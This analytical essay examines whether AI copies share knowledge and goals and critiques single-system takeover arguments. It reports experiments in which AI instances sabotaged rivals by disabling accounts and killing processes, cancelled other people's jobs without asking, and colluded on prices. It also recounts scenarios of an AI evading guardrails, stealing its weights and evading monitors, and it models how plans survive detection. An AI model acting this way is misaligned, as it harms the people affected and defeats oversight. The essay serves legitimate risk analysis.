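The hardware is especially fast at reading, because a model can process all the tokens of a text in parallel. In Epoch AI's idealised model, a rack needs about a millisecond of computing to read 8,000 tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 24 minutes, about 1.4 million times as long. An instance queued with a thousand others might need a second, which is still more than a thousand times faster than the person.

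Operators can also run fewer instances of a model to make each one faster. NVIDIA's table of benchmark targets goes up to 300 tokens a second, and Artificial Analysis plans a target of 2,000 for a smaller model. Whether a model can think fifty times faster than today's therefore depends mostly on how much operators will pay and how large the model is.

How long a task takes depends on how much a model writes as well as how fast, and a model may need far more words than a person does. If it has to write 100,000 tokens of thinking before it answers, at 35 tokens a second, it takes about 48 minutes. That is ten times as fast as a person who would need an eight-hour day, but 48 times as slow as a person who would see the answer in a minute.

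A large job can be finished sooner than any single instance could finish it. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and has 13 million lines. At ten tokens a line, one instance writing 35 tokens a second would need 43 days to write the text alone. Unless programs generated much of the text, either several instances must have worked in parallel or the writing must have been much faster than usual.

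Small differences in speed also add up. Sotala notes that a mind that is 10% faster gains more than a month over a year. That could be enough to win a race against an otherwise equal competitor.

### Work that has to wait

Amdahl's law, which Sotala applied to parallel processors, also holds for tasks that are partly thinking and partly waiting. The overall speedup is still 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*), where *f* is now the share of time spent thinking and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes.

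| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |

If a contract takes ten days to negotiate, two for drafting and eight for waiting on the other side's replies, an AI that drafts instantly still needs eight days. Growing crops, testing a drug on patients and getting a building permit also mostly involve waiting. Proving a theorem or writing a program is mostly thinking, which may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and software.

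The share of time spent waiting can change. A fast model may find a way to replace an experiment with a calculation. If the other side in the negotiation also uses an AI, the eight days may shrink to minutes. People can keep the delay where they want it, for example by requiring a human signature.

The same law limits what Sotala calls a speed explosion, in which digital researchers design faster computers, run on them, and design the next generation sooner. Suppose the first generation takes 18 months to design and each generation doubles the researchers' speed. The design times are then 18 months, 9, 4.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 36 months. But if building each generation also takes 12 months, ten generations take about 13 years. Sotala noted this bottleneck himself. To get around it, the researchers would have to speed up the factories as well.

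Running more instances of a model can help even when running it faster doesn't. Sotala cites John Gustafson, who replied to Amdahl that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A thousand instances can't make one supplier reply faster, but they can negotiate with a thousand suppliers in the same eight days, provided they don't promise the same goods to different suppliers.

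## Whether copies share knowledge and goals

A thousand instances negotiating for one buyer can avoid ordering the same goods twice only if each can find out what the others have promised and all of them are working for that buyer. Bostrom expected copies to synchronise what they know and work towards one goal.

### How copies learn from each other in training

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton describes two ways to pass on knowledge. A learner can imitate a teacher's outputs, as in education, but Hinton calls this "slow and painful". Identical neural networks can instead divide thousands of datasets among themselves and average the resulting changes to their weights. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

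The difference in bandwidth is enormous. If a spoken word carries about 10 bits, speech at 150 words a minute transmits 25 bits a second. The weights of a trillion-parameter model come to 8 trillion bits at one byte each, so reading them aloud would take about 10,000 years. (Most of those bits are not new knowledge, so the useful difference is smaller.)

In ordinary training, the averaging happens at every step. All *M* copies start with the same weights *w*. Each copy reads a different batch of text and works out how its own errors would change with each weight, which gives a list of slopes *g*. The training program averages the lists, and every copy makes the same update:

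*w*(new) = *w* − *η* · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_M) / *M*

The copies are then identical again, and each has learned from text that only the others read. The result is the same as if one copy had read all the batches at once.

Averaging at every step requires very fast links between chips. A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting copies train separately for a while before combining their weight changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version from Google with eight groups of chips, each training its own copy. At every step, the groups exchange one of 24 portions of the weights, so each weight is synchronised once every 24 steps. This used about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 after ordinary training. Google DeepMind (2026) also used the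 method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

A toy network shows why the copies need a common starting point. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and the correct overall factor is 4. One network might learn the weights 4 and 1, and another the weights 1 and 4. Both are right, but averaging their weights gives 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25.

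Now suppose both copies start from 2 and 2, and new data raises the correct factor to 4.2. One copy moves to 2.1 and 2, and the other moves to 2 and 2.1. Averaging them gives 2.05 and 2.05, which multiply to 4.2025, very close to 4.2. Averaging works while the copies are close together, so they have to synchronise before they drift too far apart.

Large networks have the same problem, because two networks that start from different random weights may use different neurons for the same job. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that copies of one trained base model are much easier to combine, partly because the earlier training determined what each neuron does.

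### Merging copies that trained apart

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested what happens when copies train separately for longer. They took small Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters and trained five specialists from each, in mathematics, programming, following instructions, multilingual tasks and safety. They then merged each set of five into one model without further training.

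Plain averaging worked best when the specialists had trained only briefly. When each specialist trained for five times as long as was ideal for it, the merged model lost 14 to 23 percentage points. A method called TIES, which drops small changes and resolves cases where specialists push a weight in opposite directions, did better with longer training.

The merging method mattered even more for safety. At 4 billion parameters, the best TIES merger refused 68.5% of harmful requests, while no plain average refused more than 25.5%. If only the safety specialist changes a weight, averaging five models keeps a fifth of that change, so a merged model can lose a restraint that one of its source models had learned.

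Merging models has not come close to pooling the experience of thousands of workers. *USA* (2026) cites research in which the first few specialists provided most of the benefit and each extra one added less. Models may not strictly need a common starting point to be merged. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) blended a cut-down version of a 32-billion-parameter model into a 3-billion-parameter one, but the two belonged to the same model family, and the smaller model's average score rose only from 54.6% to 57.2%.

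A network can also learn by training on another network's outputs. Hinton considers this kind of imitation slow, but it works between networks of different designs and can transmit more than the text seems to contain. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats an experiment in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove any output that refers to owls and train a student model on the rest. The student can still pick up the preference for owls.

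*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that this "subliminal learning" can occur even when teacher and student differ in starting weights, size and architecture, although earlier results suggested that the two might need to start from the same weights. A preference could therefore spread between models through training data that looks harmless to a human reader.

### What instances exchange at work

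Deployed instances mostly share text and files. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) studied teams whose agents could send messages and use a common folder but could not read each other's thinking or conversation history.

Sending new weights to working copies is technically feasible. In *Train High, Ship Low* (2026), one learner updated eight working copies about every eight seconds, after compressing each update from 139.5 megabytes to 2.3 megabytes. But those copies were generating practice attempts for a training run. A developer who did this with deployed agents would have to deal with forgetting and would have little time to test each new version before customers used it.

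Instances can share knowledge more completely through text than people can through conversation. An operator can copy an instance's entire context into a new instance, which then starts with everything the original had read and written.

Combining many contexts is harder. A thousand instances, each writing 35 tokens a second, produce 126 million tokens an hour, enough to fill a million-token context window 126 times. An instance that had to keep track of all the others' output would need summaries or a search tool, and would miss whatever those left out.

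Agents can also fail to use facts that would easily fit in their context. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is below chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Human groups show the same weakness because their discussions tend to focus on what everyone already knows.

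The strong form of Bostrom's claim about knowledge is therefore true while copies synchronise during training, but not after deployment, when each copy learns things the others don't know. The weak form still holds, because a copy can receive another's notes in seconds and read them far faster than a person could.

### Same weights, different aims

A model's weights determine how it responds to its context, which usually includes the job it has to do. If one instance of a model represents a buyer and another represents the seller, they will bargain against each other. They still share whatever general tendencies training gave them, such as a reluctance to lie. An unintended aim from training could also show up in every instance, whatever its instructions.

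In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom describes a "copy clan" as programs "sharing a common goal", so he explicitly assumes a shared goal. The popular version of the argument, in which copies have the same goals because they are copies, is much less plausible.

Anthropic put three instances of one model in direct conflict by assigning each to rewrite the same program in a different language. Each instance started with no information about the others, but they soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Across 120 runs per model, most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of the Mythos truces came only after one instance had locked the others out.

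Conflicts also arise when no one's instructions rule out a compromise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two arrangements in 77 scenarios where several people's requests compete for something limited. In the first, a single agent, called the coordinator, serves everyone. In the second, each person has a separate agent, and these agents form a team that can communicate. The table gives results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

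| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for a software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, which involved group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

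The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, which Opus 5 never did. With group orders, the special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but was in that agent's context at the time of ordering in only 47–67%.

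Simple changes often helped. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders, 45.5% succeeded without changes and 73.1% succeeded when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent bookings raised the Opus 5 team's success to 95%, compared with 84% for a coordinator with the original instructions. These losses seem to come more from how people set up the teams than from fixed limits of the models.

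### Teams with one goal

Srinivasan and colleagues tested a group closer to Bostrom's clan, since every agent ran on the same model and worked on the same project. In one task, a team of one project manager and eight programmers built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

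Nobody could meet both targets, so the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Each treated patient cost $4,000 and each of the others cost $500, so the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs written by a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour when it works alone therefore poorly predicts how a team of its copies will behave.

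Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and, when they did find harm, less likely to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent had an advantage of 24 points over the team. Once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the advantage shrank to 4 points. (This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker for the recommender.)

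Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most dependable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The specification barely increased testing but seems to have made the agents' choices more cautious. Ten consulting tasks gave broadly similar results. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

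### Why copies make the same mistakes

Two instances with the same weights and the same context assign the same probability to every possible answer. Random choice of tokens produces some variety, but if the weights favour a wrong answer, most instances will give it. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a game-building project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) notes that models from different companies also pick the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. They probably learned from much of the same text.

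If the errors of *N* answers have an average correlation of *ρ*, the answers are worth only as much as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured *ρ* with 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured it for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range for human forecasters. The last column applies the formula to 30 answers.

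| Source of the answers | Error correlation | Independent answers that 30 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| One small model, estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Different small models, estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Three companies' models, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Human forecasters | 0.1–0.3 | 3 to 8 |

Human errors also overlap, but a human crowd still adds several times as much information as a crowd of models. In the estimation study, the error of a team of 30 copies was a median of 1.7% lower than a single agent's. Three rounds of debate reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. The models were small and had thinking turned off, and leading models may make fewer shared errors. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

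Shared misconceptions weaken any system in which copies check each other. Voting can correct random slips, but not a mistake that all the voters make. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A reviewing copy can still catch a slip, since it reads the finished work with fresh context and different instructions.

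Shared tendencies can also lead copies to act alike without communicating. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job and a choice of two servers. One server could take six jobs and the other two. With four of the five models, nearly all the agents chose the larger server after learning that it was working again, so the groups finished about six jobs when eight were possible.

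Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average for GPT-6.1 Sol from 6.0 jobs to 7.25. Giving every agent in a group the same number lowered the average to 5.1, because whole groups then switched together. Different numbers had no effect on Claude Haiku 5.5, whose agents all kept choosing the larger server.

Acting alike helps agents coordinate when they would gain by it. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, three to eight agents each had to maximise their own profit. Even without a private channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Human sellers can do this too, so shared weights may not be the main reason. Still, people who rely on copies to compete with or report each other can't assume that cutting off communication will keep the copies independent.

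### Compared with human organisations

Human groups lose effort in many of the same ways. Srinivasan and colleagues took diffusion of responsibility partly from Darley and Latané's (1968) experiments on bystanders in emergencies, and they also cite Vaughan's (1996) study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Coordination also gets harder as a group grows, whatever kind of workers it has, because the number of pairs rises from 45 with 10 workers to 3,160 with 80.

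How much effort agents lose depends on how closely their work is connected. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, with a shared forum where they could divide up the work. They found 266 flaws, built their own tools and came to specialise. A set of independent agents found about as many flaws per token in the parts of the code that both groups searched.

Building a game together was harder because each agent's code had to fit with everyone else's. As teams grew from 10 agents to 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 managed to combine less and less of their work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most clashes by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still combined most of its changes.

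Agents that share a goal avoid one source of trouble in human organisations, their members' private ambitions. They still have to settle who tests the program and make sure that the right agent reads the right message. The strong form of Bostrom's claim about copy clans is therefore false for today's agents, even when they share a goal. Human institutions also have reputations, courts and professional norms to limit the damage, and agents have few equivalents.

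The weak form is more plausible. A company can give a thousand instances the same instructions at once, and if a safety lead helps one team, it can add one to every team the same day. Reorganising a thousand people takes far longer, and some will resist. Agents may also get better at teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many agent teams have relied on elaborate prompts, and predicts that developers will train models to cooperate instead.

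## The argument that one self-improving system takes over

The best-known argument for expecting an AI takeover is about a single system that seizes control by itself, and so would not need to get a thousand copies to cooperate. In this argument, the system becomes good at AI research and uses that skill to improve itself. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, until it is so far ahead that nobody can stop it.

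The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design even better machines. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned this idea into a formal argument. He uses "AI+" to mean a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that if people can build an AI+, it can design a better system than they could. That system can design a better one still, and the series leads to AI++.

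The argument depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% better than the last, 49 generations produce a hundredfold improvement. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers takes diminishing returns seriously but thinks a 10% gain is more likely to lead to a larger gain in the next generation. He points out that even among humans, Alan Turing's design ability was enough to produce a computer, while an average person's would produce nothing of importance.

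Chalmers argues only that AI++ will exist. Bostrom adds the takeover, which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014) summarises in four phases. Researchers build a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself, the AI becomes the main cause of its own improvement, it plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, and it finally acts openly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a takeover in more detail in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), through a story about an AI called Sable. As Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Sable gets past its safety guardrails, steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a true superintelligence only after these steps.

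### Six premises

Together, these versions rely on six premises. The first two come from Chalmers, and most of the others come from Bostrom's scenario. The third usually goes unstated, but the argument needs it because a system that becomes superintelligent within days has no time to acquire new data centres.

| Premise | Machine advantage it uses | Form it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A system reaches human skill at AI research. | Recall, exact computation | Weak |
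| 2. It raises its own ability quickly. | Self-upgrading | Strong for a rise within days, weak for a rise over years |
| 3. It does so without resources that others control. | Self-upgrading, copying | Strong |
| 4. Rivals do not keep pace. | Self-upgrading, speed | Strong, unless it starts with a long lead |
| 5. It keeps its goals through the changes. | Self-upgrading | Strong |
| 6. It carries out a long plan without ruinous error. | Recall, exact computation | Weak, if it can recover from mistakes |

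The argument also assumes that the system's goals conflict with human interests. That depends on what training instils rather than on any machine advantage.

### Skill at research

Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research work, though none of it fully autonomously. Claude's patchy recall and occasional slips haven't prevented this, because a researcher can look things up, test code and repeat experiments. The first premise therefore requires only the weak forms of the assumed machine advantages, and it looks close to true.

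But an AI that excels at AI research may not excel at gaining power. Chalmers distinguishes a self-reinforcing ability *G*, such as programming, from an ability *H* that people care about, such as waging war or making peace. An explosion in *G* matters only if enough *G* brings a lot of *H*. Chalmers leaves open how strongly such abilities are correlated, but he suggests that *G* could lead to *H* indirectly, since a brilliant designer with no talent for diplomacy could build a system that has it.

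For neural networks, that route runs into the evaluation problem. To train a better diplomat, a designer would need a way to tell good diplomacy from bad, and negotiations between governments are too rare and slow to provide much practice.

### Speed and resources

Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014) gives Bostrom's model of the speed of improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

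Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

A takeoff within days would require large gains from self-editing, and nobody has shown any. Building a new model takes much longer. Mistral spent roughly two months training Large 4. If each generation needed such a run and was twice as good as the last, a hundredfold improvement would take seven generations, or at least 14 months. Better tools and further training of an existing model could bring some of the gains sooner, but the takeoff would still be moderate.

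Bostrom expected growth to accelerate after "crossover", the point at which a system's own work drives most of its improvement. Grace uses Google to show how far away that can be. If a better search engine saves employees 10% of the 0.5% of their time that they spend searching, the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. AI's contribution to AI research is already much larger. If AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, as METR's figures imply, progress would fall by 41% without it. At a factor of 2, it would fall by half, which is one rough way to define crossover. (Progress would also collapse without the staff or the chips, so such shares don't add up to 100%.)

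Bostrom also thought a new human-level system might have easy ways to improve. It could quickly read the whole internet, or its developers could buy it more hardware. Grace doubted this in 2014, arguing that a system that could read so fast would probably have read most of the internet before it reached human level. She was right about language models, which were trained on trillions of tokens before they could do any research. Their developers also use enormous numbers of chips from the start.

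Some spare capacity does remain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, points out in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that training a capable system takes far more computing power than running one. When training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Mistral used 4,000 chips, and 4,000 of NVIDIA's GB300s could run about 230,000 agents at the rate in the coding-agent benchmark.

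But someone owns those chips, so an AI has to get permission to use them, pay for them or take them. Sable steals its weights, but a stolen copy still needs servers that have enough fast memory and whose owners won't notice it. For today's leading models, the third premise is false.

### Rivals

To take over, the system needs what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another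 participant objected that the team could steal what it needed, or win by controlling something smaller than the whole economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

The starting point also matters. A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion, but a company with a budget of $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same amount.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one project could pull ahead, because intelligence consists of many mental modules and "there's no one place to improve it." Neural networks have weakened this argument, because a single training run can make a model better at law, medicine and programming. Hanson's conclusion has held up better, since several companies have leading models, trained on much of the same text.

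In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes critics who expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many projects, technology that spreads through trade and theft, and coalitions that counter the leader. He argues from historical cases that one project could still win without a sudden jump. A three-month lead could be enough, because if AI makes research ten times as fast, three months bring as much progress as two and a half years at the old rate. The argument works only if the leader can keep its methods and weights secret, because a rival that steals them catches up at once.

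An AI could also do enormous harm with a much smaller lead than it would need for world domination. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. One of its examples is an AI that acts too early and causes hundreds of millions of deaths.

### Goals and long plans

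An AI that improves through successors keeps its goals only if training reproduces them, and nobody can reliably predict how training will shape a model's goals. Chalmers notes that an AI+ might decline to create a successor because it saw that this was not in its interests. Subliminal learning suggests one way around the problem, since a model that writes training data can use it to pass on a preference without people noticing. But the preference in that example is a fondness for owls, which is much simpler than a plan.

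The plan itself demands less exactness than one might think, provided that the AI can try again after a failure. Suppose that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and that a failed attempt exposes the plan and ends it with probability *d*. Otherwise, the AI makes another attempt. It eventually completes the step with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

Sable takes five steps before it becomes superintelligent. The table shows how an AI would do on five such steps if half of its attempts failed.

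| Chance that a failure exposes the plan | Completes one step | Completes all five |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 3% |
| 50% | 67% | 13% |
| 10% | 91% | 62% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% |

The AI is equally unreliable in every row, so the outcome depends on whether anyone notices its failures. Kraus suggests several ways to make noticing them more likely, including tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, and cheap language models that continuously check an AI's memories, emails and other output. Networks' fixed weights help because a plan that spans many tasks needs written notes, which monitors can check. But people review only a tiny share of the records that Anthropic's monitoring flags, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

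Kraus also finds the world around Sable implausible. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Since Kraus wrote, AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so Sable's mathematical ability no longer seems remote. METR's staff have also spent weeks inside Anthropic, so Kraus was right that society would not ignore such systems.

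### The laboratory version and its costs

The idea of an AI that rewrites itself in a few days on its existing hardware fits neural networks poorly. Defenders of the argument can instead suppose that the AI does research inside an AI company, which then trains the AI's successor. This version stays close to Chalmers's argument, in which each system in a series creates the next. He also expected machine learning to be what he calls an "extendible method", meaning that people who had used it to produce a human-level AI could soon improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

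The repair makes the process slower, because training runs and experiments take time. It also makes the process depend on large data centres, which governments can find and shut down. Christiano thought a state was more likely to confiscate a dominant AI company's assets than the company was to steal the world's resources unopposed.

Being visible doesn't guarantee that anyone will intervene. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they generally agreed that the US government wouldn't prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Outsiders may also see the building without knowing what happens inside, because a company can withhold the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment.

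A visible lead can itself provoke a war. The essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines that the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. China would then have a reason to consider drastic action, such as striking American data centres. A slower takeoff therefore allows more time for such a conflict to start, as well as more time to prevent a takeover.

The repair also makes it less clear who wins. If people still direct the research, any decisive advantage may belong to the company or its government. To take over, the AI must either escape from the company or gain control of it from within, perhaps by influencing the training of its successors.

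### Benthall on the limits of self-modification

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) disputes the argument's second and third premises. He treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence and asks how an ideal reasoner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem could improve. It can calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are perfect. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior, the beliefs it holds before seeing any data, because it would need data to know which prior was better. And it can gather better data, but only by interacting with the world.

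Benthall's conclusion that a system with no new hardware or data faces a limit is sound, but it doesn't establish how far away that limit is, and algorithms have kept improving by large factors. His point about priors also has less force outside his idealised model. In a real network, the architecture and starting weights serve much of the purpose of a prior, and developers compare different versions on data that the network hasn't seen.

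Later results have partly weakened Benthall's point about data. In mathematics and programming, an AI can write its own problems, attempt them and have a program check the answers, so computing power produces useful data. The same method can't show whether a supplier will keep a promise. His point about dependence on hardware has held up best.

Benthall also shows that Bostrom's explosion depends on how recalcitrance changes. If an AI's research effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion as well, intelligence grows at a constant rate. The second case corresponds to *r* = 0.5 in the earlier growth model, which is near the bottom of the range that researchers consider plausible. But he says that rising recalcitrance isn't a decisive objection.

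The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage also quotes, suggested that AI might hit the same wall of complexity that human intelligence faces. Machines would then be about as clever as people but have faster access to knowledge. AI's recent proofs are evidence against a wall at the human level in mathematics, but they don't rule one out in strategy or politics.

### Sublime on neural networks

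Sublime (2024) argues in *The AI Race* that neural networks are a poor basis for general intelligence of any kind. He writes about the systems people actually build, whereas Bostrom wrote about digital minds in general.

Sublime first argues that a network's input and output layers are fixed, so it is "absolutely impossible" for the network to connect to systems it wasn't meant to use. This argument no longer holds for agents, because a model's output tokens can form commands that reach any system its computer is connected to. Security now depends on which commands the surrounding software allows.

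He also argues that networks can't learn hard rules, and that training requires an objective with a derivative, which is difficult to define for complex tasks. An agent gets around the lack of hard rules by using a program or a proof checker. The derivative is less of a restriction than it sounds. In a simple kind of reinforcement learning, the network produces an answer, receives a reward *R* and changes each weight *w* by

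*η* · *R* · ∂ln *p*/∂*w*

where *p* is the probability it gave to that answer. Only *p* needs a derivative. *R* can come from a test that the answer either passes or fails.

Sublime took the division of AI into game players, image generators and assistants as proof that AI lacked generality. That point is weaker now that a single model can write software, prove theorems and run a long project. His complaints about made-up facts hold up better, as does his view that a general intelligence should remember its mistakes well enough not to repeat them. Most agents still depend on notes to do this.

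His most important point for the takeover debate is that repeated self-training with a fixed architecture may help a lot at first, but the improvement eventually shrinks and stops. He adds that any change to the architecture means training a new network from scratch. This is broadly right and is a good reason to doubt rapid self-improvement by a single network. But the developers of the new network keep the data, the code and everything they learned from the old one, and AI can add to all three.

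### Whether a few advantages are enough

Defenders often say that the argument doesn't require an AI to have every advantage. MIRI describes the case for AI quickly outperforming people as having "a disjunctive character", because speed or mathematical ability alone could be enough for a system that already had human-level skill in science and engineering. Bostrom listed six "superpowers", including strategy, hacking, social manipulation and technology research, and thought that an AI with some of them could develop others. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four routes to a decisive advantage and notes that they can combine. For example, an AI that had slowly gathered power might later find a way to become far more capable.

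Critics say the takeover argument depends on a long chain of conditions. Kraus grants that the Sable story is engaging but doubts that an AI would overcome one obstacle after another. The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on parables instead of evidence. In their defence, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that they present the story as only one possibility. Refuting one step of the story therefore doesn't refute their thesis, though this also makes the thesis harder to test.

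The two readings can give very different numbers. If each of the six premises has an independent 80% chance of being true, all six hold with a probability of 26%. With four independent routes, each with a 26% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 70%. But the routes probably share some conditions. If three of the six premises are common to all four routes and each route has three of its own, the probability is

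0.8³ · (1 − (1 − 0.8³)⁴) ≈ 48%

These figures are illustrations, and real premises are not independent. An AI that is excellent at research is more likely to be good at planning too, so the premises are more likely to all be true than multiplying the figures suggests.

MIRI's claim is also narrower than a prediction of takeover. One large advantage might well be enough for a system to outperform human scientists, but that would not necessarily give it power over people. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) similarly argues that the advantages on Sotala's list have to be of the right kind to support an intelligence explosion or a disaster. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that Grace quotes, objects that large increases in brain size before humans appeared brought no spectacular gain in power. He asks whether a superintelligence might compare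 to people as an elephant does to a mouse, rather than as a person does to a mouse.

The argument that one self-improving neural network takes over does not depend on perfect memory, flawless calculation or self-editing. In the laboratory version, the system mainly needs skill at AI research, a lot of hardware and enough time before anyone intervenes. Most other ways a single system could take over also require the hardware and time, so controls on who can run large models would make all of these routes harder.

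## Arguments that rest on many capable agents

Other arguments about losing control to AI start from large numbers of agents about as capable as skilled people, which companies run because the work is useful. These arguments don't require one system to pull far ahead of everyone else. They also don't depend on perfect recall or exact calculation, so the weaknesses of neural networks undermine them much less, and some of those weaknesses increase the danger.

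### Agents that seek power

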